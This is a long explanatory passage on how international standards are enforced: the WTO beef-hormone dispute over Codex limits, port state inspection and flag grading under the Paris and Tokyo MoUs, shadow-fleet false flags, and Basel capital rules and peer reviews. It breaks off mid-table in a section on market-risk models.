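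According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of the session, the European Community's observer reacted angrily, saying that the vote cast doubt on the value of Codex standards and that the Community might rethink its participation. Several EU governments dissociated themselves from that threat, and Britain dissociated itself from the whole statement.

The United States and Canada took the ban to the WTO in 1996, and a panel ruled against the EU in August 1997. The panel gave Codex standards the same weight whether Codex had adopted them by consensus or by a narrow majority. It also read "based on" in Article 3.1 strictly, so that a national measure had to give the same level of protection as the standard.

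The EU appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which rejected that reading in January 1998. The WTO ruling gives three reasons:

1. In ordinary language, "based on" is looser than "conform to". A measure that takes over only some elements of a standard can still be based on it.
2. The agreement uses the two phrases in different places, so the governments that negotiated it presumably meant different things by them.
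3. Article 3 treats harmonization as a goal for the future. The panel's reading would have turned Codex recommendations into binding rules, and the judges would not assume that states had agreed to this without much clearer wording.

The Appellate Body also called a country's choice of a higher level of protection an "autonomous right", not an exception to a general duty. A country that complains about a stricter measure must therefore present evidence that the measure breaks the agreement before the other country has to justify it.

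The EU still lost, because the judges held that even a stricter measure must rest on a risk assessment. The assessment must reasonably support the measure, but it doesn't have to quantify the risk. It may rely on a minority of respected scientists, use another country's work and allow for farmers who misuse a drug. The EU's studies looked at whether the hormones could cause cancer in general, not at residues in meat from treated cattle, and the EU had no assessment for the sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate (MGA).

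### Sanctions and a settlement

The EU kept the ban and looked for better evidence, funding 17 studies and asking a scientific committee for a new assessment. According to the European Commission's *Hormones in Bovine Meat*, the committee concluded in 1999 that one of the natural hormones, oestradiol, could start tumors and make them grow. It found possible risks from the other five, particularly for children before puberty, but could not quantify them. JECFA had reached a much more reassuring view from largely the same literature.

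The EU missed its May 1999 deadline to comply. WTO arbitrators then allowed the United States to impose extra duties on $116.8 million of European goods a year, and Canada on C$11.3 million. In 2003 the EU made the ban on oestradiol permanent and the ban on the other five hormones provisional. Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement allows provisional measures when evidence is insufficient, as long as the government seeks more evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

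A second Appellate Body ruling, in October 2008, left both the ban and the sanctions in place. The judges found that the panel had treated the EU unfairly by consulting two scientists who had worked on the hormones for JECFA. They also held that a Codex standard does not prove that the evidence is sufficient for a country that wants more protection than the standard gives.

The two sides settled in stages. Under a May 2009 memorandum of understanding, described in USTR's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, the EU admitted more hormone-free beef without duty, and the United States reduced its list of sanctioned products. The duty-free quota later reached 45,000 tonnes, but Australia, Uruguay and Argentina filled much of it, and in December 2016 the United States moved to restore its duties. In 2019 the EU reserved 35,000 tonnes for American beef, phased in over seven years,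 according to EEAS's *The European Union and the United States sign an agreement on imports* (2019). The trade site WATTAgNet reported that Canada had earlier dropped its sanctions in return for a larger quota.

The Codex limits never led the EU to allow imports of hormone-treated beef. The EU's economy was large enough to bear duties on $116.8 million of exports, whereas a small country that depends on a few export products might have given in.

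Pereira argues in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?* that Codex standards strip national regulators of their discretion although they are not binding. The 1998 ruling qualifies this argument, because it left regulators considerable discretion if they could produce an assessment and afford a dispute. They have less when a rule concerns labels. In 2002 Peru won a case against an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, because a Codex standard let sellers use the name for other species with a qualifying word such as "Pacific". The EU changed its regulation the next year. The case fell under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which also relies on international standards.

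The threat of a WTO case has since weakened. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges. A country that loses before a panel can leave the case unresolved by appealing, unless both sides have agreed to arbitration instead.

### Did the WTO make Codex more political?

*Negotiating international food standards* (Veggeland and Borgen, 2005) traces how the role of Codex, and governments' view of it, changed after the WTO agreements made it their reference point. The Commission's reports show signs of the same change. In 1995 France reserved its position on standards for cereals and pulses because WTO members might use even the standards' optional provisions as a reference. The Commission complained that its session was too short, since many issues needed longer debate now that the WTO agreements had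 made its standards more relevant.

At a later session, members adopted broad guidelines by 46 votes to 16. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United States objected that countries had not had a chance to consider how the guidelines would affect their laws under the WTO agreements. The United States had welcomed the legal weight of Codex texts in the hormone case but was wary of it for guidelines it disliked.

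The WTO was probably not the only cause, because Codex was already divided over hormones in 1991. But governments were negotiating the SPS Agreement then, so some delegates may have been thinking about its effects. Most Codex texts still pass without a vote. The disputes have mostly been over drugs that make animals more productive, where large exporters and the EU have opposite interests, as in the 2012 vote on ractopamine.

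### How far countries apply Codex texts

Nobody has a complete record of which countries apply which Codex texts. Codex does not review compliance, and members no longer notify their acceptance. Article 12.4 of the SPS Agreement calls for a list of standards with a major effect on trade, with members stating which ones they apply and why they do not apply the others. The WTO's monitoring procedure instead relies largely on members to raise particular problems. This reveals some disputes but does not show how many countries follow a standard that nobody has complained about.

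The available evidence suggests that countries use Codex standards widely but selectively. A spokesperson for the Codex secretariat told FoodNavigator in 2025 that many countries have written the Codex text on HACCP into national law. Some countries without a full set of their own pesticide limits apply the Codex ones by default. The EU generally adopts new Codex pesticide limits unless it entered a reservation when the Codex Alimentarius Commission approved them.

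Governments can also consider a standard without adopting it. Three months after the hormone vote, a British minister told Parliament that Codex limits were not binding but that the European Community considered them when it set its own limits, according to Hansard (1995). The Community kept its ban on hormones in force.

Codex also has guidelines on equivalence, where an importing country accepts a different method of control because it protects consumers equally well. Article 4 of the SPS Agreement requires the importing country to accept the method if the exporting country can show that the protection is equal. Wearne, Hinder and Heilandt (2024), in *International Standards for Regulatory Deference Relating to National Food Control Systems*, call the guidelines "appropriate but underutilised". All three have held senior posts in Codex, so they had little reason to understate its success.

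### Ships that pass and ships that call

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, gives states different powers over a ship depending on their relation to the ship. The convention refers to "generally accepted" international rules and standards, and most of those on ship safety and pollution come from the IMO.

| State | What it may require of a ship's design and equipment | Effect of the IMO rule |
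|---|---|---|
| **Flag state** | At least what the international pollution rules require | Floor |
| **Coastal state, for a foreign ship passing through its territorial sea** | No more than the international rules require | Ceiling |
| **Port state, for a foreign ship that wants to enter** | Its own conditions, which it must publish and report to the IMO | Floor, in practice |

The ceiling for coastal states exists because a ship may pass through the waters of a dozen countries on one voyage and cannot change its hull or engine between them. It can change what it discharges, so the convention lets coastal states set stricter discharge rules in their territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. Since July 2025, Denmark has used this power to ban ships in its territorial waters from discharging wash water from the most common type of scrubber, a device that washes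 sulphur out of a ship's exhaust. Ships may still pass through with the device on board.

Port states have more freedom because foreign ships generally have no right to enter a port except in distress. The United States used this freedom when it required double hulls in the Oil Pollution Act.

After the *Prestige* sank, France and Spain tried to go further by agreeing to force older single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil out of waters within 200 nautical miles of their coasts, even if the ships were not calling at their ports. Other governments and shipowners objected that the law of the sea did not allow this. France, Spain and four other countries then asked the IMO to designate the waters off western Europe as a particularly sensitive area and to ban such tankers there. They dropped the proposed ban after legal objections. In 2004 the IMO approved the area with a much milder rule, requiring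 these tankers to report 48 hours before entering.

### Basel's floor

The Basel Committee's charter allows members to go beyond its minimum requirements, and several do. The table compares minimum ratios of capital to risk-weighted assets, before the buffers that banks must also hold. Common equity is the capital that absorbs losses first.

| | Common equity | Total capital |
|---|---|---|
| **Basel III** | 4.5% | 8% |
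| **China** | 5% | 8% |
| **India** | 5.5% | 9% |
| **Singapore** | 6.5% | 10% |

A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets therefore needs at least $10 billion of capital in Singapore, $2 billion more than Basel requires.

Countries whose banks are very large for their economies have a particular reason to be strict, since taxpayers might be unable to afford a rescue. In 2011 Sweden announced that its four largest banks would need common equity of 12% by 2015. Switzerland has long required its biggest banks to hold more capital than Basel does. In June 2025, after Credit Suisse had collapsed and been taken over by UBS, the Swiss government proposed that UBS fully back its foreign subsidiaries with its own capital. The government estimated that UBS would need about $26 billion in additional capital. UBS called the increase extreme and argued that it would put the bank at a disadvantage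 to foreign competitors.

Banks sometimes act on that argument. Nordea, the largest bank in the Nordic countries, moved its head office from Stockholm to Helsinki in 2018, saying it wanted the same regulatory conditions as its European rivals. The immediate dispute was over a fee that Sweden charged banks to pay for future failures, not over capital requirements, but the move shows that a large bank can relocate in response to regulation.

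The United States has also moved back toward the international minimum. Basel's leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3% of total exposures, plus an extra amount for the most important global banks. From 2018 the United States required 5% from its largest banking groups and 6% from their main bank subsidiaries. In November 2025 American regulators replaced those fixed figures with a formula that closely follows Basel's. They argued that the old rule discouraged banks from holding safe government bonds, so competition was not the only motive.

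Basel III has one rule to counter this pressure. A country can impose an extra capital buffer of up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets when lending grows dangerously fast, and other members must apply it to their own banks' loans there. If Sweden sets the buffer at 2%, a German bank needs the same 2% for its Swedish loans. A foreign bank therefore can't undercut local banks by lending from abroad. The Committee does not require members to match most other stricter national rules in this way.

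Basel's charter lets countries set requirements above its minimum standards, but regional law can limit how far they go. When the EU wrote Basel III into a regulation that applied directly in every member state, the European Commission wanted the same capital requirements throughout the single market. In 2012 Britain and Sweden fought for the right to set higher ones. The compromise let governments add a buffer for risks to the financial system, but they needed the Commission's approval above certain levels.

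### The effect on stringency

A minimum standard makes agreement easier because a government that wants a stricter rule can accept a weak text and go further at home. Singapore, for example, did not have to persuade 27 other jurisdictions that 10% was the right figure. But Basel's minimum has no legal force, so governments can also fall short of it, as several have with the final part of Basel III. Competition also pulls stricter countries toward the minimum, so its level matters more than one might expect, given that countries are free to exceed it.

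When a standard acts as a maximum, strict countries have less reason to compromise. Exporters could use a Codex limit for hormones to challenge the EU's ban, so the EU could not treat the limit as a harmless minimum for other countries. At the same 1995 session, EU countries won a vote, 33 to 31, to postpone limits for the hormone that raises milk yields, which began a long delay. There is a good case for some restraint on stricter rules, since governments can pass off protection for their own farmers as health policy. A poor country that exports food also benefits if importers must explain why the Codex limit is not safe enough.

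A strict country gains less from blocking a Codex text than these fights suggest. Codex had no standard for the hormone MGA when the WTO Appellate Body ruled in 1998, yet the EU lost on MGA too, because countries must base such measures on a risk assessment whether or not a standard exists. A Codex limit mainly helps the complaining country, which can point to an international assessment that found the residues safe.

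## How flag states and port states enforce shipping rules

The IMO cannot fine a shipowner, so it relies on flag states to enforce its rules and on port states to catch violations that flag states miss. Enforcement by flag states is often weak because their registries earn fees from shipowners who can choose another flag, so the port states' checks matter.

### Registration and certificates

A Greek company that owns a bulk carrier can register it in Greece or in an open registry, which accepts foreign-owned ships. Open registries typically offer low taxes and let owners hire crews from any country. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define the term. In 1999 an international tribunal held that other states can't use the lack of a genuine link as grounds to challenge a ship's registration.

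Most of the world's tonnage uses open registries. At the start of 2026, the three largest registries were still Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, with about 18%, 14% and 13% of the world fleet's carrying capacity, according to *Maritime and other transport*, a data page from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Together with Singapore and Hong Kong, they held 58%.

The company picks Liberia. Under the convention, Liberia must have a qualified surveyor examine the ship, ensure that its officers are competent and investigate serious accidents. Liberia has about 5,400 ships under its flag, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, and few of them visit Liberia. Like most flag states, it therefore authorizes classification societies to do the surveys and issue certificates on its behalf. Separate certificates cover the ship's structure,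 safety equipment, radio, loading limits and pollution controls. Most last five years, with a survey every year and two inspections of the ship's bottom in that time.

The shipowner pays for the survey, so a classification society may lose a customer if its surveyor is strict. But societies also have reasons to be careful, because insurers and charterers care which society certified a ship, and courts can hold a society responsible. After the *Erika* broke up in 1999, French courts convicted the Italian society that had certified it, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012.

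When port inspectors find a defect serious enough to detain a ship, they record whether they think its classification society is to blame. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the body that coordinates port inspections in Europe and Canada, lists the results for 2023 to 2025. Inspectors blamed the Norwegian society DNV in 26 of 18,350 inspections (0.1%), the Bulgarian Register of Shipping in 11 of 273 (4%), and a group of very small societies in 35 of 342 (10%). The large societies' figures suggest that a society can be paid by the shipowner and still issue sound certificates. But a port inspector spends only a few hours on board and can easily miss corrosion inside a tank, so the true error rates are probably higher.

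### Inspection in a foreign port

The bulk carrier then sails to Rotterdam, where a Dutch inspector may board it. Port states had this power long before they used it systematically. In 1978 the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil off Brittany, and in 1982 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) to coordinate their inspections. There are now nine such regional agreements. The Tokyo MOU, which covers the Asia-Pacific, started work in 1994 and has 22 members. The US Coast Guard runs its own program.

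The inspector first checks the certificates and walks around the ship. If something looks wrong, such as an expired certificate or a crew that can't run a fire drill, the inspector examines the ship in more detail. The master may have to correct minor defects before departure or within a set time. If the ship is unsafe to sail, the port state detains it until the owner repairs it.

Each Paris member used to aim to inspect 25% of the ships that called at its ports. According to UK P&I Club's *New Inspection Regime*, a notice from a shipowners' liability insurer, the members replaced that target with a shared commitment to inspect every ship that visits the region. How often they inspect a ship now depends on its risk profile. Paris MoU gives points for features that make a ship riskier:

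| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| **Tanker, gas carrier, bulk carrier or passenger ship** | 2 |
| **More than 12 years old** | 1 |
| **Flag on the black list** | 1 or 2, depending on its record |
| **Classification society with a poor record** | 1 |
| **Company with a poor record** | 2 |
| **At least two detentions in the past 36 months** | 1 |

A ship with five points or more is high-risk. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile* lists separate conditions that a ship must meet to be low-risk, including a white-list flag, a high-performing company and classification society, and no more than five defects at any inspection in the past 36 months. All other ships are standard-risk. According to Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*, regular inspections are 5–6 months apart for high-risk ships, 10–12 months for standard-risk ships and 24–36 months for low-risk ships.

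The Greek company's bulk carrier has three points, two for its type and one for its age. If the company moved it from Liberia's flag to Tanzania's, which is on the black list with a very poor record, the ship would have five points and face inspection about twice as often. A good company with a clean ship could qualify for the low-risk group and go two years or more without a regular inspection. The scheme gives owners a reason to avoid the worst flags, which partly offsets the attraction of lenient registries.

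### How Paris grades flags

The Paris MoU grades each flag on its detentions over three years. It treats 7% of inspections as the acceptable share and allows a margin for chance:

**limits = 0.07 × N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))**

A flag goes on the black list if it has more detentions than an upper limit, on the white list if it has fewer than a lower limit, and on the grey list if it falls in between. The limits are set a margin above and below 7% of the flag's inspections. Panama had 5,731 inspections, so 7% would be 401 detentions, and a margin of about 32 gives limits of 369 and 433. Panama had 338 detentions, so it is on the white list.

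| Flag | Inspections, 2023–25 | Detentions | Share | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Norway** | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| **Marshall Islands** | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| **Liberia** | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| **Panama** | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| **India** | 45 | 1 | 2.2% | Grey |
| **Comoros** | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| **Cameroon** | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The grades separate the worst flags from the rest but are little help in ranking the others. India is grey despite a much lower detention rate than Panama's, because a single detention keeps a flag with only 45 inspections off the white list. The 7% yardstick is also lenient, since inspectors detain only about 4% of ships on average. Of the 69 flags with enough inspections to grade, 40 are white and only 10 are black. The Paris members plan to introduce a new method in July 2027, and the Tokyo members will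 follow in January 2028.

The large open registries do fairly well on other measures too. In the International Chamber of Shipping's latest flag table, reported in MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), the five largest each have at most one negative mark out of 19. The chamber represents shipowners who use these flags, but its table relies partly on port inspection records. An open registry can evidently be competent if enough of its customers want to avoid delays in port.

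### What detention and banning cost

A bulk carrier that earns, say, $15,000 a day would lose $75,000 in a five-day detention, not counting the cost of repairs, port fees and another inspection. The Paris MoU publishes each ship's inspection results, so charterers and insurers can see them. Detentions also count against the company, and a low company rating adds two points to the risk score of every ship it runs. A detention can therefore lead to more inspections for the rest of the fleet.

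The Paris members can ban a ship from all their ports. A first ban for repeated detentions lasts at least three months, and a second at least twelve. From 2023 to 2025 the members banned 45 ships, 33 of them for repeated detentions, 11 for not going to the repair yard they were supposed to visit, and one for leaving port while under detention. A ban also lowers the shipping company's rating, according to the UK P&I Club.

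Bans are rare, however. In 2025 there were more than 16,000 inspections and 19 bans, up from 15 bans the year before. An owner can also send a banned ship to work in another region, where it may still pass inspection.

### Whether inspections work

Inspectors found at least one defect on most visits to ships in 2025, according to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

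| | Paris MoU | Tokyo MOU |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspections** | 16,474 | 35,546 |
| **Inspections that found defects** | 60% | 65% |
| **Detentions** | 688 | 1,255 |
| **Detention rate** | 4.18% | 3.53% |

The Tokyo members inspected about two-thirds of the roughly 30,000 ships that visited their region. Fire safety was the largest category of defects in both regions. The detention rate around the Black Sea reached 6.78%, the highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. Some of the differences between regions may reflect how strict the inspectors are, as well as the condition of the ships.

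The Paris detention rate has risen by more than a third since 2019, when it was about 3%. That could mean ships have become worse or inspectors have become better at choosing which ones to inspect. The Paris MoU treats the rise as a possible sign of falling standards but could not trace it to any particular type of defect.

According to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, the Tokyo MOU takes the region's falling accident rate, and its correlation with the detention rate, as proof that inspections work. This is weak evidence, because ships also became newer and better equipped over the same period. Studies that follow individual ships are more useful. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) analyzed about 4,000 Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 and found roughly 60% fewer defects at a ship's next inspection. Part of that fall may be chance, since a ship inspected at its worst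 will tend to look better next time. Knapp and Franses (2007) estimated that an inspection lowered the probability of a very serious accident by about 5%. Both results could be right if many of the defects that owners fix would not have caused a very serious accident.

### Ships of states that never joined

A treaty normally binds only the states that have joined it. Under that rule alone, a shipowner could avoid MARPOL by registering a ship in a country that had not joined. To prevent this, MARPOL requires its parties to apply its rules to non-parties' ships as far as necessary to ensure that those ships get "no more favourable treatment". The SOLAS protocols contain a similar rule, and the Paris MoU has an annex on how to inspect such ships.

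The United States has not joined the Ballast Water Management Convention. An American ship that calls at Rotterdam must still show that it manages its ballast water as the convention requires. Its own government can't issue a certificate under the convention, so the inspector needs other evidence that the ship complies.

Port states can also enforce an IMO amendment against ships flagged in a state that rejected it, as Prehn points out. But they can do so only when a ship enters their ports, so the principle has little effect on ships that trade only between countries outside the treaty.

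### Auditing the flag states

Port inspections check ships but not the governments that register them, so the IMO also audits its member states. These audits were voluntary for a decade and became mandatory in January 2016. Auditors from other member states check how a government carries out the main safety and pollution treaties as a flag state, a port state and a coastal state. They look at its laws, its staff and how it supervises the classification societies it relies on. The IMO aims to audit each member about every seven years.

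Auditors often find that states lack the necessary legislation. Even when tacit acceptance has bound a state to an amendment, in many countries the amendment has no domestic force until the state writes it into national law. Auditors also often find that governments have too few qualified surveyors or do not properly check the work of classification societies.

The audited state must submit a plan to correct any problems the audit finds. Other members can see a summary of the findings, but publishing an individual report requires the state's consent. The IMO's combined reports on common problems do not name countries. The audit carries no penalty because the IMO's founding convention gives it no power to punish members. Governments would probably have resisted a compulsory audit that could lead to sanctions, and they might have been less open with the auditors.

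The Paris MoU adds a small incentive by making an audit one of the conditions for low-risk status. However, a flag state only has to show that the audit took place, not that it went well, and all 40 white-list flags meet the condition. The Gambia is also on the Paris list of audited flags, but Tokyo MoU inspectors detained ships under its flag 17 times in 2025, in 32% of inspections, the highest rate of any flag they inspected regularly. Some of those ships may have been using the flag without permission.

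### The shadow fleet

The shadow fleet consists of tankers, mostly old and with hidden owners, that carry oil in breach of sanctions on countries such as Russia and Iran. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) cites an estimate of about 1,000 ships, or 15–20% of the world's tankers. Many of these ships have lost access to reputable registries, classification societies and insurers, so their owners look for others that make fewer checks.

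Some owners invent a registration. By November 2026 the IMO had identified 587 ships flying false flags, up from 529 in April, according to Schuler's *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (2026). Nearly 40 countries had reported misuse of their flags. Fraudsters set up websites that imitate real maritime authorities, and some ships have claimed to be from countries with no international registry. In May 2026 Cameroon told the IMO that 39 ships were unlawfully using its flag, as S&P Global's *Russia tanker operators step in as others in non-G7 fleet retreat* (2026) reports.

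Port state control misses many of these ships because they sail past European coasts from Russian ports to Asia without stopping. The Paris MoU warns that such ships fall outside its regular system. Russia has been suspended from the Paris MoU since May 2022 but is still a full member of the Tokyo MOU, whose database is in Moscow. China, also a Tokyo member, carries out more inspections than any other member, but as a major buyer of Russian oil it has less reason to turn away the ships that bring it.

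When these checks fail, there may be no owner or insurer to pay for the damage. The *Caroline Bezengi*, a 25-year-old tanker carrying 800,000 barrels of Russian crude, ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman. By September 2026 oil had reached the mainland, and cleanup estimates ranged from $200 million to $500 million. FleetLeaks reports that the registered owner had dissolved, the flag state had suspended its registry over fraud, and no insurer had come forward.

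### Boarding ships and the move to the Russian flag

False flags can also give other governments legal grounds to board a ship. On the high seas, a warship generally needs the flag state's consent to board a foreign merchant ship, but Article 110 of the Law of the Sea convention makes an exception for a ship reasonably suspected of having no nationality. In January 2026, 14 European states warned that they might treat ships with multiple or unclear flags as stateless, according to gCaptain. Several countries also check the insurance of tankers in the Baltic and North Seas, according to PISM's *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure*.

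Authorities boarded and detained about 13 tankers in European and British waters in the first half of 2026. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a think tank, found that the number of falsely flagged ships in Russia's shadow fleet fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June, according to FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026). The IMO's count of falsely flagged ships rose over part of the same period, but it covers ships of all kinds and depends on when governments report them, so the two counts do not necessarily conflict.

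But many tankers stayed in the trade by switching to the Russian flag. CREA counted 107 that did so between January 2025 and June 2026, enlarging Russia's registry by 36%, according to The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched* (2026). The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2026) argues that this removes coastal states' justification for boarding. The Russian flag also discourages these states from boarding, since stopping a Russian ship could mean a confrontation with the Russian navy, which escorts some tankers.

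Reflagging also has a drawback for Russia, which becomes responsible for these ships' safety. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) argues that the fleet had depended on Russia's ability to deny any link to it. A coastal state hit by a spill would know which government to hold to account, but knowing this would do little to pay for the cleanup if Russia refused to cooperate.

The IMO adopted guidelines on ship registration in April 2026 that call for better checks on owners and better records. They may help honest registries spot fraud, but they are not binding, and a fake registry has no reason to follow them. Coastal states have continued to rely on boarding. On December 1 an EU naval force boarded the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it was stateless. Three days later, at a Paris conference of about 40 countries, a group of governments pledged to board and inspect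 more ships "within international law", according to EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*. The pledge gives them no new legal powers, so a tanker with a valid Russian registration can still sail past their coasts.

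## How banking supervisors review one another, and where final Basel III diverges

The Basel Committee publishes a grade for each member's banking rules, whereas the IMO needs a member's consent to publish its audit report. The Committee can't punish a member for a low grade, so it relies on peer pressure. Its members promise to implement the standards, a public dashboard shows which of them have done so, and experts from other members check whether the national rules match the text. The pressure seems to work on technical gaps, but not on large members that deliberately depart from a standard. Members agreed on most of the final part of Basel III in 2017 and were supposed to apply it from January 2023. In early December 2026, the United States still had no final rules.

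### How a review works

The Basel Committee created the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) in 2012. Each member reports its own progress for the dashboard, and other members review the content of its rules. The Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out the procedure for these reviews, which take about a year.

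In a review of Canada, for example, Canadian regulators first compare their rules with the Basel text. The Committee's secretariat then picks experts from other members, typically six plus a team leader for a review of risk-weighted assets. The leader and Canada agree on a timetable and a sample of banks, which should normally hold at least 60% of the assets of the banks subject to the standard.

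One expert goes through each part of the Canadian rules line by line and flags anything that does not clearly comply. A second expert drops the flagged differences in wording that have no practical effect. The team then discusses the remaining gaps with Canadian officials and may meet Canadian banks without the officials present.

Canada can still correct its rules until a cut-off date, two and a half to three months before the report comes out. Its grade reflects any corrections made by then. The Committee can postpone the date, ordinarily by no more than three months, if this would lead to materially better rules. A review probably has the most influence at this stage, when the findings are confidential and Canada can fix a problem without first receiving a bad grade.

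A separate team of three or four people checks the draft report, and the Committee approves it by consensus. Canada can comment when the Committee meets but takes no part in the decision. If members can't fully agree, the report records the minority's views in a footnote.

The experts review only the written rules. The IMF and the World Bank separately assess whether banks follow those rules and whether supervisors enforce them.

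### The four grades

The team grades each component of a standard and then the whole, using the same scale:

| Grade | Combined effect of the gaps on financial stability or fair competition between countries |
|---|---|
| **Compliant** | None |
| **Largely compliant** | Limited |
| **Partially non-compliant** | Significant |
| **Non-compliant** | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

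The third grade was called "materially non-compliant" until October 2025, when it was given a milder-sounding name. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2022) carries a note that the new name is meant to be clearer.

The grade depends on how much the gaps matter rather than how many there are. Where possible, the team calculates how a gap changes the ratios banks report. Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, and its country has left out a rule that would add $2 billion to those assets. The bank reports a ratio of 12%, but under the full standard it would report 11.8% (12 ÷ 102). The team also considers whether a gap that is harmless today could become important within about three years.

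Some gaps can't be quantified, such as a missing rule on who in a bank must approve its models. The experts use their own judgement on these, and such gaps can lower a grade but not raise it. A country can't make up for a gap by being stricter elsewhere. The overall grade should normally be at most one notch above the lowest component grade, although the team may depart from this if it explains why.

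Because of the output floor, two gaps in a country's rules can be harmless separately but matter together. Suppose a bank's models give risk-weighted assets of $75 billion, and the standardized approaches as its country has written them give $100 billion. The floor is 72.5% of the standardized figure, or $72.5 billion, so it has no effect. Suppose also that two gaps in the national rules have each reduced the standardized figure by $3 billion. Closing one gap would raise the floor to about $74.7 billion, which is still below the models' figure. Closing both would raise it to about $76.9 billion, and the bank would have to use that figure instead of its models' $75 billion.

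| | Standardized figure | Floor | Risk-weighted assets the bank must use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **National rules** | $100 billion | $72.5 billion | $75 billion |
| **One gap corrected** | $103 billion | $74.7 billion | $75 billion |
| **Both gaps corrected** | $106 billion | $76.9 billion | $76.9 billion |

A team that tested each gap alone would conclude that neither had any effect. The handbook therefore tells teams to remove all the gaps at once before they set the overall grade.

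After a review, a country has to report back only if it changes its rules, and it may then ask the Committee for a better grade. Future review teams should normally look again at the most important gaps, but the Committee has no penalty for a country that leaves them in place.

### The EU's bad grade in 2014

The Committee published its reviews of EU and American capital rules on the same day in December 2014. A&O Shearman's *The Basel Committee Assesses the EU Implementation of the Basel Capital Framework* lists the EU's component grades, and the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* gives the American ones.

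| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Compliant** | 8 | 7 |
| **Largely compliant** | 4 | 4 |
| **Materially non-compliant** | 1 | 2 |
| **Non-compliant** | 1 | 0 |
| **Overall grade** | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

The two sets of grades are similar except for the EU's one non-compliant component, which covered the risk that the other party to a derivative contract fails to pay. Such a contract loses value when the other party becomes less creditworthy, even before it misses a payment, and banks lost heavily this way in the financial crisis. Basel III therefore added a capital charge for this risk, known as credit valuation adjustment (CVA) risk. The EU exempted banks' contracts with many non-financial companies, pension funds and governments from this charge, partly so that companies could insure themselves cheaply against changes in exchange rates and interest rates.

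The EU's other low grade was for banks' own credit models. *Europe barely passes global bank rules test* (Jones, 2014) reported that the Committee marked the EU down for its lighter treatment of government debt. Banks that used models for other loans could still apply the standardized risk weight, often zero, to government bonds.

The World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014) attributes both of the low American grades to a different cause, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Act bars bank regulations from referring to credit ratings, because rating agencies had badly misjudged mortgage securities before the crisis. Regulators therefore could not copy a Basel rule that sets capital according to a rating, even if they agreed with it.

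The European Commission replied in its *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014) that the EU applied the standards to all 8,000 of its banks, although Basel designed them for large international ones. That is a fair point about the burden on small banks but a weak defense of the CVA exemption, which mainly helps large banks because they sell most of the derivatives.

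*The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argued that complying better was in the EU's own long-term interest. But the rating agency Fitch pointed out that the EU would have to change its capital law to fix all the main problems (The Global Treasurer, *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch*, 2014). The supervisors on the Basel Committee could not change that law themselves.

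The EU had promised to move closer to the standard, and the Basel Committee lists four annual follow-up reports from it, for 2016 to 2019. The Committee lists no formal reassessment of the EU's capital rules, though Japan had one in 2016. When the EU wrote the final part of Basel III into law in 2024, ten years after its bad grade was published, it still kept the CVA exemption.

Britain has had better results since it left the EU. In December 2025 the Basel Committee graded it largely compliant on both the rule that banks must have enough stable funding for a year and the limits on how much a bank may lend to a single customer or group, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). These reports were the last in a round of reviews that began in 2018, so a member could wait seven years for its grade.

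### What final Basel III changed

The final reforms introduced the output floor, restricted banks' credit models and revised the standardized weights for loans. They also replaced banks' own models of operational risk, such as losses from fraud or computer failures, with a standard formula. Members planned to apply the reforms from January 2022, but postponed this by a year at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

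The rules for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in market prices, come from the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). The Committee began the review after banks lost far more on trading in the financial crisis than their capital rules had allowed for. It published a standard in 2016 and revised it in 2019.

The FRTB separates assets that a bank holds to trade from those it intends to keep more strictly than earlier rules did, because banks had moved assets to whichever category required less capital. It also requires supervisors to approve models separately for each trading desk. A desk whose model fails the tests must use the standardized approach, which the FRTB made more sensitive to risk.

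The FRTB also changed what the models measure. The old rule used value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, which does not show how bad those days could be. It now uses expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days.

Suppose a bank simulates 1,000 days for two portfolios. The worst 25 days are as follows, and losses are smaller on all the others:

| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
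|---|---|---|
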